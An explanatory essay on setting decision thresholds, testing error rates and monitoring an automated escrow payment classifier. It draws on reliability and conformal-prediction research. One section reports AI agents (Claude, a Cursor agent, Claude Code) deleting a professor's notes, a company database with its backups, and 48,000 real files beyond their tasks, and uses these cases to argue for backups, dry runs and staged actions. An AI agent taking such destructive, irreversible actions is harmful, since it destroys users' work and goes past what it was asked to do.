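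Independent arguments help because all of them would have to fail for the conclusion to be wrong. A 2008 report on the Large Hadron Collider first argued that any black holes would decay almost immediately. It then argued that stable black holes would probably keep their electric charge, which would make them harmless. Finally, it argued that if stable, uncharged black holes could quickly consume the Earth, any made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

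### Losses that are hard to price

A certain loss of $5 and a 1% chance of losing $500 have the same expected cost. Treating them as equally bad is reasonable for a service with 100,000 claims, whose losses average out, but less so for a loss the service could not survive. Suppose one wrong payment of $5 million would bankrupt the service, and holding back a correct one would cost $10,000. Minimizing expected cost gives a threshold of 99.8%, so the service would release a payment that is 99.9% likely to be right. After 1,000 such payments, it would have a 63% chance of having gone bankrupt. L should include everything the service loses by going out of business, but that amount is a guess, which makes the threshold a guess too.

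Other losses cannot be priced at all. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible". One is a loss of flexibility, which can be priced, as in the valley example. The other is a loss that differs in kind from losing money, such as the extinction of a species. Robert Dillon's night in jail was also a loss of this kind, since compensation would not undo it.

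Very large losses cause a further problem known as Pascal's mugging. If L is big enough, even a tiny probability of disaster forbids the action, so anyone can block any action by describing a terrible enough outcome. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people should act on low probabilities when the harm would be great. It replies that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster from AI are far from tiny. This answers the objection for AI but doesn't say how small a probability people may ignore.

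An alternative is a fixed limit, such as a rule that no program may make a final payment above $10,000 until a person has confirmed the delivery. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a fixed limit when they score AI agents. They keep it out of the overall average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still score well. They cite aviation's target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* argues formally for caps that nobody can adjust for a set period. Such a cap can be valuable if people would not know at once that they had passed a dangerous tipping point, but it is irrelevant if they would.

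A fixed limit also protects against motivated estimates. Someone who wants to release a payment can find a reason to estimate L a little lower, and a limit set in advance leaves less room for that.

In *Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues against making precaution a general rule, because there are risks on all sides and a rule against every risk forbids every step, including doing nothing. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) still recommends paying to keep options open when a harm is irreversible and poorly understood, but warns that removing the worst case can sometimes cause more serious problems than it solves. These objections don't rule out a limit on final payments, because holding the money usually costs little, but a similar limit on treating meningitis would kill patients. It seems best to use expected cost where L is known fairly well, and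 to add fixed limits where L is a guess and waiting does little harm, though proving that a system meets those limits is a separate problem.

### A year of lecture notes

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes after he asked it to renumber some pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) identifies him as William Baude of the University of Chicago and reports that he recovered the files only because Dropbox kept old versions where the agent couldn't reach them.

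The task would have saved Baude a few minutes, but it risked a year of work. Suppose the notes were worth $20,000 and leaving the pages as they were would have cost $2. An agent would then need to be 99.99% sure that a command wouldn't destroy the notes before running it. Because the old versions were available, a mistake meant only some lost time and worry for him.

### Making actions easier to undo

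Reducing L is often easier than becoming more certain. The table shows how different safeguards change the threshold when B is $2.

| Arrangement | Average loss from a mistake, L | Threshold |
|---|---:|---:|
| Final payment at once | $500 | 99.6% |
| One-day hold, during which 60% of buyers with missing parcels complain | $200 | 99.0% |
| $50 at once and $450 after the same hold | $230 | 99.1% |
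| Deleting files with no backup | $20,000 | 99.99% |
| Deleting files with a backup that costs $50 to restore and fails 1% of the time | $250 | 99.2% |

Holding payments for a day gives evidence time to arrive, but it makes every honest seller wait. If a day's wait costs a seller 10 cents, holding all 97,120 verified payments costs about $9,700. The hold prevents 60 of the 100 wrong payments, which saves $30,000. It would not be worthwhile if buyers rarely looked for their parcels on the first day.

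A backup lowers L only if the agent can't destroy it too. Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds. A blog post, Smith's *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), says the backups were lost too.

An agent that has to rename 10,000 files can first rename ten and let someone look at them before it continues. The pause is essential. Splitting a payment into ten parts and sending them all within a second protects nobody, because the service doesn't check the result of one part before sending the next.

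In a dry run, a program lists what it would do without doing it. If someone asks for new page numbers and gets a list of files to delete, they can spot the mistake before anything is deleted. The trial has to be separate from the real data, though. In September 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). Cross reports that the user had told it to change only a test copy, but a link between folders led it to the real project.

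## What testing would justify relying on the system?

Given the costs set out earlier, the escrow service should pay without calling the buyer only if fewer than 1 in 500 of those payments (0.2%) are wrong. If a wrong payment cost $50,000 instead of $500, the limit would be 1 in 50,000, or 0.002%. To show that the error rate of its "verified" verdicts is below the limit, the service has to find out what happened to real parcels independently of the check.

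### How many error-free cases are enough?

Suppose staff pick n "verified" deliveries at random, call the buyers and learn that every parcel arrived. If the true error rate were p, the chance of n correct verdicts in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the same formula to surgeons for complications that none of their patients had experienced, if n is above 30.

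If one parcel is missing, the calculation uses the chance of at most one error, (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1). Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 4.7/n.

| Missing parcels found | 95% upper bound | Verdicts needed for a 0.2% limit | Verdicts needed for a 0.002% limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1,500 | 150,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 2,370 | 237,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 3,150 | 315,000 |
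| 3 | 7.8/n | 3,880 | 388,000 |

The service has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it plans 1,500 calls but extends the test to 2,370 whenever it finds one missing parcel, a check with a true error rate of 0.2% gets two chances to pass, so it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

An error-free test is also hard for a good system to pass. The escrow check's true error rate is about 0.1%, half the limit, yet it would complete 1,500 verdicts without an error only 21% of the time. For the check to pass 90% of the time, the test would need about 14,000 verdicts and have to allow up to 19 errors.

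When developers fix a fault after an error, keeping the failure in the record and assuming the fix changed nothing is more conservative than restarting the count from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites this result from a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright. The choice matters most when the error comes early. If the 100th verdict is wrong, the system needs about 2,270 more correct verdicts if the error stays in the record, compared with 1,500 after a fresh start.

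The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If the 1,500 deliveries came from 30 couriers, each of whom was either always honest or always dishonest, the test would contain only 30 independent cases, and the upper bound would be about 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that when tests may be correlated, a record with no failures can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with a few. This is probably because tests that were all nearly the same would also produce a record with no failures.

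### The limits of testing

Engineers met this problem in aviation, where a typical requirement is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran a single copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

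Repairing the software as failures appear doesn't shorten the wait enough. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Extrapolating that trend, Butler and Finelli calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to cause a failure.

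They allow an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. A program that receives one input a day in service, but takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 1.3 years of testing. The exception doesn't cover the escrow classifier, because although a computer can score 150,000 photos in an afternoon, someone still has to find out what happened at each door.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and then sees it run for a time t₀ without failing, the observer should give it a probability of t₀ / (t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. The program therefore has an even chance of running for another t₀ without failing. By the same reasoning, 1,500 error-free verdicts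 give an even chance that the next 1,500 will be error-free.

An observer who starts with strong evidence of reliability needs less testing, so Littlewood and Strigini examined where such evidence might come from. A developer's good record helps only modestly. If all nine of its earlier products met the requirement, the estimated chance that the tenth will is 10/11, or 91%, assuming the new product is like the old ones. Proofs and separately written versions of the software have the limits described earlier. Combining these kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed for some requirements.

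Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed a way around part of the problem. Write f for the probability that the software has no dangerous fault at all, and q for its chance of failing on each use if it does have one. Then

P(no failure in n uses) = f + (1 − f)(1 − q)^n

If design reviews and proofs justify an f of 99%, the chance of never failing is at least 99%, however large n is. Flight tests and later experience then limit how bad q can be. A few thousand test flights may support a prediction about a small fleet's first six months, but not about the hundreds of millions of flights that an aircraft type may make. If those six months pass without a failure, they support a prediction for a larger fleet over the next six. Rushby and colleagues call this bootstrapping.

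The argument depends on f, which is largely a matter of judgment. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complained that nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They also wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, which moves the doubt to whether the program that marks the test results is correct. They rejected a view others had attributed to them, that some fixed failure rate is the lowest anyone can demonstrate for any system.

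For the escrow classifier, f is zero because the classifier is known to make mistakes. The formula may still apply to the short program that sends the money, since people can realistically hope that it never pays the wrong account. Gradual expansion is useful for both. Researchers on self-driving vehicles have developed it further. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes policies that tie each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction based on the miles already driven.

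Experience from one setting is weaker evidence of reliability in another. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a vehicle has completed 200 test scenarios in a new setting without failing. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises confidence in its reliability only from 84% to about 90%, and adding more of them has almost no effect.

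### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed limit

The rule of 3/n tests a threshold that somebody has already chosen. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, showed how to use one set of cases both to choose a threshold and to guarantee its error rate. The escrow service would proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at the data, it fixes the classifier, the error limit (0.2%), the acceptable chance of a false guarantee (5%) and a list of thresholds from strictest to loosest.
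2. It draws a random sample of claims that played no part in training, and finds out whether each parcel arrived.
3. For the strictest threshold, it counts the accepted claims and the missing parcels among them. It then calculates how likely so few missing parcels would be if the true error rate were exactly 0.2%.
4. If that probability is 5% or less, it certifies the threshold and repeats step 3 with the next one. It stops at the first threshold that fails.

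With a sample of 10,000 claims, and errors in the proportions used throughout the escrow example, the results would be:

| Threshold | Claims accepted | Parcels missing | Chance of so few if the true rate were 0.2% | Certified? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.99 | 7,841 | 1 | 0.0003% | Yes |
| 0.97 | 9,314 | 4 | 0.005% | Yes |
| 0.9 | 9,712 | 10 | 1.5% | Yes |
| 0.8 | 9,785 | 24 | 86% | No |

Testing several thresholds normally makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. The fixed order prevents this. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the strictest bad one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

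Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, uses a simpler rule but needs a loss that never rises when the threshold becomes stricter. The error rate among accepted claims doesn't qualify, because a stricter threshold might happen to remove mostly correct verdicts. Wrong payments as a share of all claims do qualify, since a stricter threshold can only prevent payments. For a limit α and a sample of n claims, the service picks the lowest threshold at which

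(wrong payments in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 10,000 claims and a limit of 0.1%, the sample may contain at most nine wrong payments. The added 1 counts the next claim as a wrong payment, so the threshold is at least as strict as the one the service would have chosen if it had known that claim's outcome and included it in the sample. Each of the 10,001 claims was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one leads to a wrong payment is no more than the average rate across all of them, which is at most α.

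The two methods offer different guarantees. *Learn then Test* limits the chance of choosing a bad threshold to 5%. Conformal risk control limits the average error over all the samples the service might have drawn, so a particular sample can still produce a threshold whose average error exceeds the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to outline growths in medical images, with a 10% limit on the average share of a growth that the outline missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87% and the standard deviation was 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have been above 10%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to losses that can both rise and fall as the threshold changes, provided that adding or removing one case barely changes the resulting risk. For irreversible payments, *Learn then Test*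 seems the better choice, because the service will use one threshold from one sample, and a low average over other samples would not offset its losses.

Neither method can make a weak system meet the limit without making it decline more cases. Kotte (2026) calculates in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that a system with an error rate of μ across all cases must decline at least (μ − α) / (1 − α) of them to meet a limit of α. With 2% false claims and a limit of 0.2%, the escrow service must hold back at least 1.8% of claims, even with a perfect ranking.

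### What the guarantee averages over

The procedure certified a threshold of 0.9, although 1.5% of the parcels with scores between 0.9 and 0.97 were missing, which is more than seven times the limit. The average error rate stays low because most accepted claims score above 0.99 and are almost always true.

As with calibration, a good average can hide a bad result for one group. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) notes that the usual guarantee can hold even if every error falls on the same group. Running the procedure separately for each group fixes this, but each group then needs its own large sample. For example, even an error-free test of 390 apartment deliveries only gives an upper bound of 0.8% on the error rate for apartments.

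Dividing the cases into still smaller groups cannot guarantee the answer for a single parcel, which has either arrived or not. Someone who needs more assurance about that parcel has to get more evidence about it.

### What invalidates a test

All of these guarantees assume that future claims come from the same population as the sample. Kotte tested cases where they don't, using older open language models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on tasks such as finding names in text. Kotte set a threshold on one dataset and applied it to another on which the model's overall error rate was above the limit. In 14 of 16 such transfers, the error rate among the answers the model gave exceeded the limit.

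These changes were abrupt, and Kotte looked at cases where the new data were hard for the model, so the result doesn't show how often guarantees fail in ordinary use. Kotte also tried a method that adjusts the threshold after each answer, and it failed in the same 14 cases. That result is harder to interpret because, according to the paper's description, the method lowers the threshold after errors, which would make the model answer more often just when it was doing badly.

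If the mix of cases is all that has changed, the service can reweight its old sample. Suppose it called 1,000 buyers, 900 in houses and 100 in apartments, and now half of its deliveries go to apartments. It can count each apartment case nine times as heavily as each house case. The estimate then depends so much on those 100 calls that it is only about as precise as one from 360 equally weighted cases. Reweighting fails if apartment deliveries have become riskier.

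Couriers who want to cheat can change their photos in response to the check, and testing on an old sample won't detect this. Suppose a new image generator lets them add false claims equal to 0.5% of the service's volume, and half of these score above 0.97. For every 100,000 existing claims, the service would make 250 wrong payments on top of the 40 it already makes at that threshold. The error rate would rise from 0.04% to about 0.3%, which is above the limit.

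Buyers, whose reports the service uses to establish outcomes, can also cheat. *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* (Husain, 2026) reports a café's claim that a customer used an AI-generated photo to support a refund request. This is a single accusation, but it shows why staff should investigate when a buyer who stands to get a refund denies receiving a parcel.

Developers can spoil a test by using it too often, even if conditions stay the same. Suppose they try 20 versions of a classifier on the same 1,500 deliveries and keep one that makes no errors. If every version has a true error rate of 0.2% and their mistakes are unrelated, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. To reduce that chance to 5%, the service would need to require about 3,000 error-free verdicts from a version, or test the chosen version on a fresh sample that nobody has used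 for tuning.

The service also cannot measure its false rejection rate if it learns outcomes only for accepted claims. Buyers complain about missing parcels after a payment, but nobody reports that a rejected claim was true. A classifier retrained only on accepted claims never learns from the ones it wrongly rejected. In Kotte's study, a monitor that received outcomes for every case, including those where the model gave no answer, correctly certified none of the 16 transfers.

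### Audits, trial runs and a stopping rule

A random audit supplies the missing outcomes. Software picks claims at random after the classifier has scored them, and an employee who hasn't seen the scores finds out what happened. Auditing only suspicious claims would catch more fraud per call, but it wouldn't measure the error rate among all claims. The sample should include some held claims, and couriers must not know in advance which deliveries it will include.

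If staff audit 1,000 deliveries and cannot reach ten buyers by phone, the unresolved cases are five times the two errors that a 0.2% limit allows. Leaving them out could understate the error rate, because a buyer who has moved away is hard to reach and their parcel may also have gone missing.

A new system can first run without acting on its results. The classifier scores each claim and records what it would have done, but employees decide the payments by calling buyers, so its mistakes don't affect payments. However, a courier has no reason to fool a photo check that doesn't control any money, so this trial gives little evidence about how well the classifier detects forgeries. The service can learn more by paying people to forge delivery photos, and then by releasing money automatically for a small share of claims.

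After release, the service needs a rule for when to stop. Checking a 95% bound every day would eventually raise a false alarm by chance. A method based on betting avoids this. The service starts a running score at 1 and updates it after each audit of an automatic payment:

- If the parcel arrived, it multiplies the score by 0.992.
- If the parcel is missing, it multiplies the score by 5.

The two factors compare an error rate of 1% with the limit of 0.2%, since 0.99 / 0.998 = 0.992 and 0.01 / 0.002 = 5. The score behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the error rate is above the limit. If the true rate is 0.2% or lower, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks it. Kotte's certification method uses the same mathematics, but with bets that the error rate is below the limit.

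If the error rate for automatic payments rose to 2%, the score would typically reach 20 after about 150 audits. At 1%, it would take about 400. A long run of correct verdicts makes the score very small, which would delay a later alarm, so the service should reset it to 1 each month. The 5% chance of a false alarm then applies to each month separately.

### What the EU AI Act asks providers to declare

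Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy. Providers must declare that level in the instructions for use, along with the metrics they used. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. EU lawmakers postponed these duties along with the human oversight requirements. A photo check for parcels would probably not count as high-risk.

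The Act doesn't set a minimum accuracy, a sample size or a metric. The provider of a system like the escrow check could declare an accuracy of 98.9%, even though, as shown earlier, that barely beats accepting every claim. A buyer should ask for the error rate among accepted cases, the upper bound on that rate, the number of cases behind it, and how the provider learned the outcomes of those cases.

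### An evaluation plan for the escrow service

Suppose the service receives 100,000 claims a month and wants to release payments automatically when a mistake would cost up to $500. It sets the threshold at 0.97 instead of 0.9, because calling the buyer is worthwhile for most claims with scores between the two. At 0.97, it expects to accept 93,140 claims a month, 40 of them false.

The service records its goal, which is to show that no more than 0.2% of claims scoring 0.97 or higher are for parcels that did not reach the buyer. It also names the classifier version and freezes it.

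In a two-month trial run, software randomly picks 3,900 claims scoring 0.97 or higher, with no more than one per courier. Employees call each buyer before anyone pays, and visit if nobody answers. The classifier passes if no more than three parcels are missing, counting unresolved cases as missing. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.2% would pass less than 5% of the time, while one as good as the example's would pass 91% of the time. The calls cost $3,900, and visits cost extra.

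The service pays people to submit 300 forged delivery claims using the latest image generators. If 2% of all claims are false, the service can let through up to about 9% of the false ones and stay within its limit. The classifier therefore fails if more than 19 of the 300 forgeries pass. Real fraudsters may be more skilful than the hired ones, so the service repeats the test every quarter.

In the first month, the service automatically releases a random tenth of the qualifying payments and calls the buyer about the rest. If nothing triggers a suspension, it then releases all qualifying payments automatically, except in groups, such as apartment buildings, that have too few tested cases or too many errors. It keeps calling the buyers in those groups.

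**Monthly audits.** Employees audit 1,000 automatic payments chosen at random, at a cost of about $1,000, and a smaller number of held claims. They update the running score after each audit of an automatic payment. Any of the following suspends automatic release:

| Event | Why it suspends release |
|---|---|
| The running score reaches 20 | The audits indicate that more than 0.2% of payments are wrong |
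| On any day, fewer than 90% of claims score 0.97 or higher | The usual share is 93%, and a drop this large almost never happens by chance with over 3,000 claims a day |
| More than 19 of 300 new staged forgeries pass | Couriers may be able to use the same technique |
| More than two of the month's audits remain unresolved | The unknown cases alone could exceed the limit |
| Someone changes the classifier, the courier's app or the definition of "delivered" | The test results describe a different system |

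During a suspension, the service goes back to calling buyers before it pays. Making these calls for claims it would otherwise release automatically costs about $93,000 a month, compared with $20,000 in expected losses from wrong payments, so managers will be under pressure to end the suspension early. The plan should name someone who can order a suspension without their approval, and should allow automatic release to resume only after staff have found the cause and the system has passed a new test on fresh cases.

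The plan doesn't cover payments where a mistake would cost $50,000. Calling the buyer before each of those payments costs $1, so skipping the call would save money only if the error rate were below 0.002%. Showing that would take at least 150,000 calls without a single missing parcel. That is more than a month's claims, and couriers could change their methods before the test ended.
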